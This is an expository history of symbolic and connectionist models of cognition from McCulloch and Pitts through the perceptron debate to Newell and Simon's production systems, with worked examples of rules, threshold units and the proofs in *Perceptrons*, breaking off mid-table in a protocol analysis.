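# Symbolic and connectionist models of the mind: how each came to dominate, from the 1950s to 2026

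## Two ways to model the mind, and how to tell which was ahead

A computational model of the mind is a computer program or set of equations that performs a mental task in roughly the way its makers think people do. The task may be adding numbers, reading a word or remembering a face. Researchers compare the model's answers, mistakes and timing with those of human volunteers, and revise the theory where they differ. Psychologists and computer scientists have built such models since the 1950s, mostly of two kinds.

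Symbolic models treat thinking as explicit rules that build, compare and change structures made of symbols. Connectionist models, also called neural network models, treat it as activity that spreads through a network of simple units loosely patterned on nerve cells. The symbolic approach dominated the early decades of cognitive science. According to *Philosophy of Cognitive Science* (2024), neural networks have since posed an increasingly important challenge to it.

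### Three rules that can add

Symbolic modellers have most often written their theories as production systems. A production system has three parts: a set of if-then rules, called production rules; a working memory, which holds the currently active information; and a procedure for choosing a rule when several could apply. In each cycle, the program compares the "if" part of every rule with the contents of working memory, picks one rule that matches, and carries out that rule's "then" part, which usually changes working memory.

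Whitehill (2013), in *Understanding ACT-R*, writes out six production rules for adding numbers column by column. Three simpler ones can handle 15 + 19:

- *Write*: if the goal is to add a column and the column contains digits, then write the last digit of their total and move the goal one column to the left.
- *Carry*: if the goal is to add a column, the column contains digits and their total is 10 or more, then write the last digit, put a 1 above the next column and move the goal one column to the left.
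- *Stop*: if the goal is to add a column and the column is empty, then delete the goal.

| Cycle | Working memory at the start | Rules that match | Rule that fires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal: ones column. Digits 5 and 9 | Write, Carry | Carry | 4 in the answer, 1 above the tens column |
| 2 | Goal: tens column. Digits 1 and 1, plus the carried 1 | Write | Write | 3 in the answer |
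| 3 | Goal: hundreds column. No digits | Stop | Stop | No goal left; the answer is 34 |

In the first cycle two rules match, and the program has to choose. Modellers call this step conflict resolution, and each method of doing it amounts to a small theory of how people decide what to do next. This program picks the rule with more conditions, so it applies *Carry* rather than *Write*. If it picked the rule with fewer conditions, it would answer 24, like a child who forgets to carry. *Stances*, a handbook chapter on production systems by Schunn and Klahr, lists other methods: preferring rules that match the newest items in memory, ranking the rules in a fixed order, or favouring rules that have led to success before.

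The rules never refer to one another. *Carry* affects the tens column only because it leaves a 1 in working memory, where another rule can match it. LibreTexts' *A Classical Architecture for Cognition* compares this to insects building a nest, where each insect's change to the nest prompts the next insect's action. The rules also depend on the fact that 5 + 9 = 14. ACT-R, a production system that the psychologist John Anderson and colleagues developed, keeps such facts in a memory separate from the rules.

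### One unit in a network

A connectionist model has no list of rules. It consists of units, each with a level of activation (a number, often between 0 and 1), and of connections between them. Each connection has a weight, the number that sets how strongly one unit excites or inhibits another. Thomas and McClelland (2022), in *Connectionist Models of Cognition*, give the standard formula for what happens at a unit $i$:

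$$net_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j, \qquad a_i = F(net_i)$$

A unit multiplies the activation $a_j$ of each unit that feeds into it by the weight $w_{ij}$ of the connection and adds up the products. The function $F$ then turns the sum into the unit's own activation. In the simplest case, $F$ is a threshold, so the unit is on if the sum exceeds some value and off otherwise.

Suppose a unit has a threshold of 0.65 and three inputs, with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.3. If the first two inputs are on (activation 1) and the third is off (activation 0), the sum is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, so the unit turns on. If only the second input is on, the sum is 0.2 and the unit stays off. If all three are on, the negative weight lowers the sum to 0.4 and the unit stays off.

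Many networks replace the threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve, such as $F(net) = 1/(1+e^{-net})$. A sum of 0.7 then gives an activation of about 0.67, and a sum of 0.2 gives about 0.55. Because the curve is smooth, a tiny change in a weight always produces a small, calculable change in the output, and the main learning methods for networks with several layers depend on this.

Learning means changing the weights. Suppose the threshold unit gave 0 when all three inputs were on, but should have given 1, so the error is 1. The delta rule, a simple learning method, changes each weight by the learning rate times the error times the input's activation. With a learning rate of 0.1, every weight rises by 0.1, to 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. The sum for that input is now 0.7, and the unit turns on. Its outputs for the other two patterns stay the same, though in general they could change.

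A modeller must also decide what the units stand for. One option is to give each thing its own unit, such as one for "horse" and one for "pig". The other is a distributed representation, which codes each thing as a pattern over many units, with each unit helping to code many things. If the units stand for features such as "has hooves", "swims" and "has fangs", the network represents a horse as one pattern of activity and a pig as another that overlaps it. Similar things get similar patterns, so what a network learns about horses carries over in part to donkeys without an explicit rule.

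### What each kind of model assumes

In a production system, a piece of knowledge is a rule, such as *Carry*, that a modeller can read, edit or delete. Anderson (1996), in *ACT*, estimated that skill at writing recursive programs (programs that define a function in terms of itself) consists of about 500 such rules. He also claimed that all intelligence is the gradual accumulation and tuning of many small units like these. The rules are only partly independent, as Schunn and Klahr concede, because many work only if others have left things in memory in exactly the right form. In a network, by contrast, knowledge of carrying is spread across all the weights, and a modeller has to infer it from the network's behaviour.

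This difference shapes how the models learn. A production system gains a skill rule by rule. In Anderson's theory, a student can form a new rule from one worked example by noticing how one line of a solution turns into the next. A network learns by repeatedly making small changes to many weights. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes a small network with 100 input units, 100 output units and 100 examples to learn. It has 10,000 weights, so a single pass through the examples takes a million weight calculations. No one has to write rules for the network, but it needs far more practice than the student. Learning something new may also disrupt what it learned before. Most production systems from the early 1970s could not learn at all, and when modellers later added learning mechanisms, some of the models stopped working.

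A typical production system compares all its rules with memory at once but fires only one rule per cycle, and this limit yields predictions about time. When Anderson's group measured how long college students looked at each symbol of an equation, the first symbols took about 400 milliseconds each. Anderson attributed about 300 milliseconds to seeing and encoding the symbol and 100 to firing one rule. The plus sign that followed took about 500, which he explained by a second rule. EPIC, a later production system, lets every matching rule fire in the same cycle. A network does most of its work through many units acting at once and needs only a modest number of steps in sequence. This suits tasks such as recognising a face, which people do quickly and without being able to report any steps.

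The two kinds of model also respond differently to damage, though the difference is less clear-cut than connectionists have sometimes suggested. Without *Carry*, the program above still adds 12 and 13 correctly, but it gets 15 + 19 wrong every time. A unit with a threshold of 0.65 and 100 active inputs, each with a weight of 0.01, could lose any 34 of those inputs and still turn on. Networks with many small connections therefore tend to get gradually worse under damage, while conventional programs often fail outright. Thomas and McClelland count this gradual decline among the features that networks share with human cognition. But brain injury can also be selective. Schunn and Klahr point to patients who can learn new skills but not new facts, as one would expect if the mind stored rules and facts separately.

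### Marr's three levels

Whether both kinds of model can be right depends on what each one describes. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that any information-processing system can be explained at three levels. As the psychologist Gentner (2010) summarizes them, the computational level concerns what information the system computes and why, the algorithmic level how it represents and computes that information, and the implementational level the physical material that carries out the computation.

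When a person and a pocket calculator add, they do the same thing at the computational level, because both turn two numbers into their sum. They may differ at the algorithmic level, because a person may go column by column in tens or count on their fingers, while most calculators use another procedure. At the implementational level, one is made of neurons and the other of silicon. An explanation at one level does not settle the others. We can know that a system adds correctly without knowing how it adds, and two machines made of different materials may follow the same procedure.

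Much of the later dispute was about where neural networks belong in this scheme. Some defenders of symbolic models put them at the implementational level, arguing that rules and symbols are the right account of thinking and that a network shows at most how a brain might run them. Researchers have built production systems out of network units. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky argued in 1988 for a level in between, below symbols but still part of psychology. Other connectionists went further and said that rules only approximate what people do, and that a network can behave as if it followed a rule without containing one. If they are right, both camps are describing the procedure the mind actually uses, and at most one account of any given task can be correct. Gentner notes that cognitive psychologists like to work at the algorithmic level, so the dispute mattered most there.

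What symbolic and connectionist models can compute does not settle the dispute between them. Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2017), in *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, review results showing that the two are in practice equivalent in what they can compute, and that translating one into the other slows the work only by a polynomial factor rather than an exponential one. A theorist can treat that as close to a tie, but a brain has to respond in a fraction of a second, and even a moderate slowdown may make it too slow. This is the connectionists' standard objection to keeping Marr's levels apart. Thomas and McClelland argue that, in real time, some computations are easier than others on a given kind of hardware, so the nature of neurons should limit which procedures psychologists consider.

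### Ways to measure dominance

Which approach was "ahead" at a given time depends on whether we measure its share of published papers, its share of research money, its place in textbooks as the normal way to do things, or its prestige. These measures can give different answers. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) reports that a small circle of symbolic researchers at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the funding that ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the US Air Force gave to AI research from 1964 to 1974. Textbooks tend to change slowly and may still teach an approach after most new work has moved to another. Prestige is the hardest to measure. In *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, Guest and Martin study neural networks both as scientific instruments and as "emergent arbiters of the zeitgeist", and counting papers would not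 measure that second role.

Cardon and colleagues compiled the longest record based on papers. In February 2018 they searched the Web of Science, an index of scientific publications, for two sets of terms. The symbolic set included "expert system", "knowledge representation", "theorem prover" and the programming languages Lisp and Prolog, and it returned 65,522 publications. The connectionist set included "artificial neural network", "perceptron" (an early learning network), "backprop" and "deep learning", and it returned 106,278. They then compared how many publications each body of work cited in each period from 1935 to 2005, adjusting for the size of the index.

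The lead changed hands twice. Networks led at first, in the years of cybernetics, the study of feedback and self-regulation in animals and machines. Symbolic work gained ground from the early 1960s and led from about the middle of that decade until the early 1990s. By the mid-1990s networks clearly led again, roughly ten years before the advances that made very deep networks practical. Deep learning therefore cannot have caused the second shift, but it may distort how that shift appears in the citation record. The record starts in 1935, long before anyone used most of the search terms, so it apparently dates the works cited and not the papers that cite them. If so, the many deep-learning papers of the 2010s that cited network research from the 1990s would make that research look more influential than it seemed at the time.

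The choice of terms matters more for the history of psychology. The symbolic list includes "minimax", which is also a term in statistics, but omits "production system" and "cognitive architecture" (a fixed set of mechanisms, such as ACT-R, meant to support models of many different tasks). The connectionist list omits "connectionist". The study could therefore miss a psychologist's model of how children learn to add, but it would count an engineer's network for forecasting river levels. It covers artificial intelligence, so it is only indirect evidence about models of human thought.

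Rothe, Rich and Li (2018), in *Topics and Trends in Cognitive Science (2000-2017)*, come closer. They sorted 6,920 papers from the annual conference of the Cognitive Science Society into 20 topics using a topic model, an algorithm that groups texts by which words tend to occur together. The neural network topic shrank from its earlier peak and had begun to recover by 2017, while its content shifted from connectionist models of mental abilities towards models of neurons and brain circuits. Probabilistic modelling, which treats thinking as reasoning about uncertain evidence and is neither symbolic nor connectionist by definition, more than doubled its share and became the largest topic. None of the 20 topics was production systems, which suggests that they were no longer a large part of the conference. They may still have appeared in a smaller topic, because the model fitted the papers better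 with up to 100 topics, and Rothe and colleagues kept to 20 partly to make the results readable.

The rise of a third approach also limits what the citation record can show. *Leveraging Language Models for Interpretable Analysis of Narratives in a Large Corpus* (2025) treats it as common knowledge that neural networks went out of favour for a time at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference that began with them, while probabilistic methods rose. A ratio of network work to symbolic work cannot show this, because networks can be ahead of symbolic models while losing ground to a third approach.

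Shares can also change without any researcher changing their mind. *Interdisciplinarity at the Journal and Specialty Level* (2012) quotes Gentner's count that psychologists made up about a quarter of the authors in the journal *Cognitive Science* in 1978 and more than half in 2008. If psychologists and computer scientists favour different models, a change of authors alone will change the mix. An approach with a small share may also still be active. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) surveyed 84 cognitive architectures and found 49 still under active development. None of these counts isolates cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain carries out mental abilities, so the common claim that symbolic models are now rare there needs separate evidence.

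## Neural networks and symbolic programs begin together, and networks lose, 1943 to 1973

Both approaches descend from a theory published in 1943 by the neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician Walter Pitts, which described how networks of nerve cells could carry out logic. Historians and scientists call it a landmark of cybernetics, according to Abraham in *(Physio)logical Circuits*.

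### Nerve cells as logic

In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) reasoned that because a nerve cell either fires or does not, its firing can stand for a statement that is either true or false. They assumed that a cell fires when a fixed number of inputs arrive together, that a single active inhibitory input blocks it, and that the wiring never changes. On these assumptions, they showed how to describe any network without loops as a logical formula and how to build a network for any formula of a certain broad class.

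Their example was an illusion in which a cold object feels warm if it touches the skin for a moment, but only cold if it stays there. McCulloch and Pitts supposed that separate receptors detect warmth and cold. In their network, the cell for "feels warm" fires if the warmth receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier but not two steps earlier. The cell for "feels cold" fires if the cold receptor fired at both of the last two steps. Two cells between the receptors and these output cells are enough to produce the illusion.

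McCulloch and Pitts added that a network of this kind, given a tape to read and write, can compute anything computable by a Turing machine, the mathematician Alan Turing's idealized model of a computer. If networks do logic, psychologists could study the logic and leave the cells to biologists, or they could study the cells and ask how a network comes to have the right connections.

McCulloch and Pitts said little about how connections form. They proved that a fixed network with loops can imitate one whose connections change, but warned that this did not explain learning. The Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb proposed an explanation in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949). He suggested that if one cell repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger. Cells that are often active together, for instance whenever a person sees a particular face, would in time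 form a "cell assembly", a group that can stay active after the face is gone. Hebb described this in words rather than equations, so no one could calculate what such a system would do.

### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, wanted to make ideas like Hebb's precise enough to calculate with. In *The Perceptron* (1958), he took a position he called "connectionist", that the brain stores what it has seen as new or altered connections that make some responses more likely, not as a picture. He objected that the models of McCulloch and Pitts and others needed wiring too precise for a real brain, and he gave his own network, the perceptron, largely random wiring. He argued that the number of units and connections, which a scientist could in principle measure in a brain, was enough to predict how it would learn. He conceded that the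 theory was too primitive to rival existing theories of human learning.

A perceptron has three kinds of unit. Sensory units respond to light falling on an artificial retina. Each association unit receives fixed connections from some of the sensory units. If it has two excitatory connections of +1, one inhibitory connection of −1 and a threshold of 2, it fires only when both excitatory points are lit and the inhibitory point is dark. The response units add up weighted signals from the association units and fire if the total reaches a threshold. Only the weights on these signals can change.

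The Mark I, a room-sized machine that Rosenblatt's group built in the late 1950s, had 400 light sensors, 512 association units and eight response units. Small motors turned dials to set the weights. According to Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, it was the first important neural computer.

Rosenblatt published his learning rule in 1960. It is the same as the delta rule for a threshold unit. In symbols, the weight $w_i$ on an input with activation $v_i$ changes by:

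$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(t - o)\,v_i$$

Here $t$ is the output that the trainer wants, $o$ is the output the unit gave, and $\eta$ is the learning rate.

Suppose a unit with two inputs has to learn "and", so it should fire only if both inputs are on. Its threshold is 1, the learning rate is 0.4, and the weights start at 1.2 and 0. The table leaves out the case where both inputs are off, because the sum is then 0 and the unit correctly stays off.

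| Step | Inputs | Wanted | Sum | Output | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1 (wrong) | 0.8, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 (wrong) | 1.2, 0.4 |
| 4 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.2, 0.4 |
| 5 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1 (wrong) | 0.8, 0.4 |
| 6 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8, 0.4 |

With weights of 0.8 and 0.4, the unit gets every case right and the rule makes no further changes. Step 3 undid step 2's entire correction to the first weight, so it is not obvious that the process must end. Rosenblatt's convergence theorem guarantees that if any set of weights solves the task, the rule will find a solution after a finite number of corrections, whatever the starting weights. Marvin Minsky, who became the perceptron's best-known critic, later said that he had not believed this at first and admired Rosenblatt for guessing it.

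The theorem applies only when a solution exists, and it provides no way to determine in advance whether one does. In the same year Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff, engineers at Stanford, published a similar rule. It measures the error before applying the threshold, so a bigger mistake leads to a bigger correction. Backpropagation, the method later used to train networks with several layers, generalizes this rule.

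The Office of Naval Research, which paid for the perceptron, announced the project to the press in July 1958. In the demonstration, an IBM 704 computer simulating a perceptron learned to tell whether a square was on the left or right of its field, and was correct in 97 of 100 trials. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence.

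Rosenblatt's scientific papers were more cautious. A simple perceptron groups pictures by how much they overlap on the retina rather than by shape, so it would not recognize a square on the left and a square on the right as the same kind of thing. He also wrote in the 1958 paper that it could not in general handle relations, as in "name the object left of the square", and that this seemed to require a more advanced system.

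### Programs that search for a solution

The relations that the perceptron could not handle were easy to write down in the new symbolic programs. In 1956 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, of the RAND Corporation and the Carnegie Institute of Technology, had a running program, the Logic Theorist, that proved theorems in logic. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*.

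The Logic Theorist proved statements by working backwards. To prove B, it looked for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and then tried to prove A, which might lead it to a third statement. Trying every chain of steps would have taken far too long, so it used rules of thumb, or heuristics, to decide which to try. Newell, Shaw and Simon presented the program as a theory of human problem solving in *Psychological Review* in 1958, the same year Rosenblatt published the perceptron there.

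Their next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), separated the method of solving problems from knowledge of any one subject. Its method, called means-ends analysis, was to compare the current state with the goal, pick out a difference, and look up in a table which operations reduce differences of that kind. If GPS could not yet apply an operation, it set a subgoal of meeting the conditions for applying it. A person who wants to be in another city may reason in the same way. A plane would reduce the distance, but planes leave from airports, so the next problem is how to get to the airport.

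Logic problems suited the method well. Suppose GPS has to turn the expression "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R":

1. R stands on the left and should stand on the right. The table links differences of order with a rule that swaps the two sides of an "and". The result is "(not-P implies Q) and R".
2. The right-hand sides now match, but the left-hand side contains "implies" where the goal has "or". A rule that replaces one connective with another gives "(P or Q) and R".
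3. P and Q are in the wrong order. A swap gives "(Q or P) and R", which is the goal.

Newell and Simon then gave problems of this kind to students. They taught the rules as ways of rewriting strings of letters, without explaining the logic, and asked the students to think aloud as they worked. They compared each transcript with the program's trace, the printed record of the goals GPS had set and the rules it had tried. In a comparison published in 1961, much of one student's talk matched the trace. The student noticed the same differences and tried similar rules in a similar order. There were also mismatches. At one point, for example, the student went back over an earlier decision, which GPS had no mechanism for doing.

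This was a new kind of evidence, because psychologists usually compared theories with averages over many people, whereas here each remark by one person could count for or against the program. But people can report only the thinking they can put into words, and the researchers had developed the program partly by studying transcripts like the ones it was meant to explain. The evidence also came from puzzles with clear rules, where step-by-step reasoning is most likely, and nothing comparable existed for how people recognize a face.

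Rosenblatt objected to the symbolic modellers' whole procedure. He wrote in 1962 that they describe a behaviour as exactly as they can and then design a program that produces it. He preferred to start with a class of physical systems and find out which behaviours emerged. The two sides disagreed about psychology as much as engineering, but the symbolic side increasingly had the better tools. Its researchers had developed languages, such as LISP, that store symbols in chains, with each item holding the address of the next. A program could then insert or delete an item by changing one or two addresses instead of moving everything after it.

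### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky had worked on neural networks before he turned to symbolic programs. In the early 1960s he and the mathematician Seymour Papert, who joined him at MIT in 1963, began studying what perceptrons cannot do. They published their results in 1969 as *Perceptrons*.

The simplest case is exclusive-or, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is on. No single threshold unit connected directly to the two inputs can compute it. Let the weights be $w_1$ and $w_2$ and the threshold $\theta$. The unit must meet four conditions:

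$$0 < \theta, \qquad w_1 \ge \theta, \qquad w_2 \ge \theta, \qquad w_1 + w_2 < \theta$$

Adding the middle two conditions shows that $w_1 + w_2$ is at least $2\theta$. Because $\theta$ is positive, $2\theta$ is more than $\theta$, which contradicts the fourth condition. On a graph with one input on each axis, no straight line separates the two cases where the answer is yes from the two where it is no, so the learning rule would keep changing the weights forever.

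One extra unit solves the problem. It has a threshold of 1.5 and receives each input with a weight of 1, so it fires only when both inputs are on. It connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and also receives each input directly with a weight of 1. If only one input is on, the output unit's sum is 1 and it fires. If both are on, the sum is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and it stays off.

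Rosenblatt's perceptron already had units of this kind. An association unit connected to both points could compute exclusive-or, so that function alone was not a serious problem for the Mark I. The deeper question was what happens on a large retina when each association unit is connected to only a small part of it. Minsky and Papert called the largest number of points connected to any one association unit the *order* of the perceptron. They thought parallel computation was interesting only if it combined simple, local information, and they wrote that "if we do not make restrictions, we do not get a theory".

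Parity is the question of whether the number of lit points is odd or even, and with two points it is the same as exclusive-or. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity on a retina of $n$ points only if at least one association unit sees all $n$. The proof has four steps:

1. Any association unit that sees up to $d$ points can be replaced by a weighted sum of simpler units, each of which fires when all the points in some group of at most $d$ are lit.
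2. Parity does not depend on which points are lit, only on how many. If a set of weights works, its average over all rearrangements of the retina also works, so all groups of the same size can have the same weight.
3. If $k$ points are lit, the number of fully lit groups of size $j$ is $\binom{k}{j}$, a polynomial in $k$ of degree $j$. The whole sum is therefore a polynomial in $k$ of degree at most $d$.
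4. As $k$ goes from 0 to $n$, the answer changes at every step, so the polynomial must cross the threshold $n$ times. A polynomial of degree $d$ can do so at most $d$ times. Hence $d$ is at least $n$.

Minsky and Papert showed that the order needed to determine connectedness, meaning whether all the lit points belong to a single figure, also grows without limit as the retina grows. On a retina of 100 by 100 points, some units would each need input from many hundreds of points.

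They gave a simpler proof for perceptrons whose association units each receive input from only a small circle of the picture. Their example has three long horizontal bars, one above another. At each end, a short link joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom one. If both links go to the same bar, the remaining bar is loose, so the figure is connected only if the links go to different bars. No circle covers both ends, so moving one link changes the sum by a fixed amount, whatever the position of the other. When both links start at the top, moving either one down connects the figure, so each move alone must raise the sum above the threshold. Making both moves raises it further, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected. This is exclusive-or again, with the two inputs at opposite ends of a picture.

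Minsky and Papert pointed out that an ordinary serial program solves these problems easily. To test connectedness, it can find a lit point, erase everything connected to it, and check whether anything remains. David Block, a Cornell mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that people cannot see parity or connectedness at a glance either. Nobody can look at a newspaper photograph and immediately tell whether it contains an odd number of dots. His argument was reasonable if the perceptron was a model of human perception, but weaker if it was a model of thinking in general, because people can solve both problems by counting or by tracing the lines.

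The theorems apply to perceptrons with one layer of adjustable weights and association units of limited reach. They do not rule out computing parity or connectedness with several layers, and researchers already knew that multilayer networks could compute any logical function. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins had used exclusive-or to explain the limits of a single layer and recommended adding more, but noted that nobody had found a general way to train the middle layers. Minsky and Papert had no theorem about training them. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension" to several layers "is sterile", and called confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem.

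### Why researchers dropped networks

Neural networks were already in decline before *Perceptrons*, the book popularly blamed for killing them, came out. Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved, shows that the main American projects were in trouble by 1965 or 1966, at least three years before the book. In the citation record that Cardon and colleagues compiled, symbolic work also gains from the early 1960s.

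Widrow's group at Stanford had built networks with up to 1,000 adjustable weights and tried to train machines with two adjustable layers. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Their learning rule did work very well for rejecting jamming in radio antennas and, later, for cancelling echoes on telephone lines. By the mid-1960s Widrow had moved to this work. He thought the book's results were good mathematics but largely irrelevant, because his group had long been studying more complicated networks.

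The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) had started its own project after Rosenblatt visited and asked for help building better adjustable weights. Its machine, Minos, had 6,600 weights made from magnetic cores. In one early test, after 75 rounds of training on the same 75 images of military map symbols, it still made about five errors per round. The group could not train a second layer either. When the Army's money ran out, the group hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach it LISP, and built Shakey, a mobile robot that planned its actions with symbolic programs.

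Minsky's arguments had nonetheless reached these researchers well before the book. He and Rosenblatt argued publicly at conferences in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and in a 1961 paper Minsky wrote that perceptrons could probably never recognize figures with two separate parts. He also consulted for SRI a couple of times. The book mattered most as the final statement in a debate that most network researchers had already left.

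#### Money and computers

Network researchers also had less money. Olazaran quotes the sociologist James Fleck's 1982 figure that ARPA provided some 75% of US funding for AI in the ten years from 1964. Fleck also reported that ARPA preferred to concentrate its resources in a few centres. Cardon and colleagues instead say that a small circle of researchers received 75% of what ARPA and the Air Force spent. MIT, Carnegie and Stanford got the large grants, and their leading researchers, including Minsky, worked on symbolic programs.

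Rosenblatt depended on the Office of Naval Research for funding. Marvin Denicoff, who managed grants there, remembered typical sums of $40,000 to $50,000, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or millions. Rosenblatt failed to persuade ARPA to fund a large machine, and he could not get a security clearance, apparently because he had taken part in the peace movement during the Korean War. A colleague at Cornell recalled that Rosenblatt had once received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and blamed the loss of funding on the Mansfield Amendment, which from 1970 tied Pentagon research money to military needs. The amendment came too late to explain the crisis of the mid-1960s, though it may have hurt Rosenblatt's last projects.

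Access to computers was also unequal. ARPA's centres had large digital machines, but SRI's network group got its first in June 1964, four years into the project, and had to build its networks physically until then. Network researchers were trying to make adjustable weights from motors, electroplated wires and magnetic cores, and each new design required new hardware, whereas a symbolic researcher could change a theory by editing a program. As digital computers improved and became cheaper and more common, symbolic research benefited immediately. Network research could in principle benefit too, because a digital computer can simulate a network, but many network researchers thought the digital computer was the wrong model of the brain, and the machines they could use were slow at simulating networks.

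It is unclear whether more money would have changed the result, but two officials who had dealt with Rosenblatt's grants doubted it. Marshall Yovits, who funded the perceptron in its early years, thought a larger machine would have been pointless with the technology of the time.

#### How people read the book

Minsky and Papert were open about competing for resources. In *Perceptrons* (1969), they wrote that they felt a "therapeutic compulsion" to dispel what they saw as a mistaken faith in holistic, distributed machines. Papert wrote in 1988 that "there was some hostility in the energy behind the research", and that part of their drive came from seeing money and effort wasted on misleading applications. Minsky gave Olazaran a milder account, saying that by 1965 network researchers were asking for money for bigger machines but did not seem to be getting anywhere, so he and Papert tried to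 work out what such machines could do. In the 1988 edition, they denied that the book had stopped network research, which they thought had stalled for lack of ideas.

In a later article, Olazaran argues that the "official" reading, that Minsky and Papert had shown neural networks to be hopeless, grew out of the rise of symbolic AI as an institution. Block and Widrow saw the limits of the single-layer perceptron as a reason to study networks with more layers. But by 1969 the people who might have argued for this reading had left, and symbolic researchers ran the leading laboratories and edited the collections. The best-known anthology of the period, *Computers and Thought* (1963), had already left out neural networks. Its editors wrote that progress in that approach was "barely discernible" and used the term "cognitive models" only for symbolic ones.

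This account explains well why a narrow theorem acquired such a broad meaning, but it is less convincing as a full explanation of why the research stopped. Olazaran holds that technical superiority results from the settlement of a controversy and so cannot cause it. Yet the network researchers he interviewed repeatedly said that they had left because they could not train more than one layer, and several had moved on by 1966 to work that succeeded. Their testimony about their own failures is more credible because they gave it more than twenty years later, when networks were back in fashion and blaming Minsky would have been easy. Most likely, a real technical obstacle stopped the projects, the concentration of money and computers gave people somewhere better to go, and the book then discouraged newcomers from trying again.

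### Networks outside American AI

Rosenblatt kept working on Tobermory, a perceptron named after a talking cat in a story by Saki, until he died in a boating accident in 1971. He hoped it would see, hear and describe what was in front of it.

Others continued to work on neural networks in places where the quarrel over AI funding mattered less. In Edinburgh, David Willshaw, Peter Buneman and Christopher Longuet-Higgins described in 1969 a network that stores pairs of patterns in the same set of connections and produces one when given the other. Teuvo Kohonen in Finland developed related memory networks from 1972. In Japan, Shun-ichi Amari worked on the mathematics of learning networks, and Kunihiko Fukushima worked on layered networks that pick out visual features.

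Some of this research aimed instead to explain how the brain works. In 1969 David Marr proposed that the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, learns skilled movements by changing the strength of particular connections. In 1973 Christoph von der Malsburg, in Göttingen, simulated a small patch of visual cortex with a learning rule like Hebb's. Without being given correct answers, its units came to respond to lines at particular angles, like the cells David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found in the cat's brain.

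## Production systems as theories of the whole mind, 1967 to 1990

While a few groups kept network research alive, Newell and Simon changed the form of their symbolic theories. GPS had attacked every problem the same way, by finding a difference from the goal and reducing it. By 1970 they had records of people proving theorems, playing chess and solving number puzzles, and this method did not fit all of them. In *Human Problem Solving*, a 1971 article that condenses the last chapter of their 1972 book of the same name, they call the method a special case of selective search, in which people use whatever information the problem offers to choose the next step.

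They also doubted that a mind could grow into a program like GPS. The parts of an ordinary program depend on one another so closely that disabling one usually stops the whole program, so it is hard to see how a learner could build one in small steps. A production system looked easier to acquire, because a new rule can be added without changing the others. A chess player who learns to notice an open file, a column with no pawns on it, has gained the condition of a new rule and can attach a move to it. Simon and Newell acknowledged the resemblance to older theories in which learning links a stimulus to a response, but a rule's action depends on a test the person applies rather than on the stimulus itself.

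### One person and one puzzle

Newell published the leading example of this kind of analysis in 1967. A person known only as S3 had to solve DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. There are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits. Someone who tested five a minute would need about a month, but many people solve it within ten minutes.

Solvers work on the column with the fewest unknowns. The rightmost column is 5 + 5, so T is 0 and a 1 carries over. The fifth column from the right, O + E = O, works only if E is 9 and a 1 carries into it. Solvers fill in the letters in roughly the same order, which Simon and Newell took as evidence that people work one step at a time with little short-term memory. But the puzzle's structure almost determines that order, so it reveals little about how any one person thinks. To study that, Newell and Simon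 needed a protocol, a transcript of everything the person said while working.

Waterman and Newell (1971) lay out the opening of S3's session in *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*. The analyst first infers S3's problem space, meaning the kinds of thing S3 can know (such as "T is 0" or "R is odd") and the operations that produce new knowledge. S3's four operations are processing a column, assigning a value, listing the possible values, and testing whether a digit is allowed. The analyst then draws a problem behaviour graph, in which each box is a state of knowledge and each line is the operation that led to the next state. When S3 returns to an earlier state, the graph starts a new row below.

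Finally, the analyst looks for rules that would choose the same operations. Four of S3's rules, in plain words, are:

- *Use news*: if a letter has a known value, then find a column that contains the letter and process it.
- *Check*: if S3 has worked out a letter's digit, then test whether that digit is allowed.
- *Pick*: if the goal is to find the values of several letters, then choose one and make it the goal.
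- *Pursue*: if the goal is to find one letter's value, then find a column that contains it and process that column.

| Phrases | What S3 says | Rule that fires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–7 | Each D is 5, so T is zero | *Use news* | T is 0, and 1 carries into the second column |
| (silent) | | *Check* | 0 is allowed for T |
| 10–11 | Are there other Ts? No | *Use news* | No column found |
| 14–19 | Mentions the As, the Ls, then the Rs | *Pick* | New goal: find R |
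| 20–22 | Two Ls make an R, with a 1 carried | *Pursue* | R is odd |
| 23–25 | Explains again why R is odd | None of the four | |

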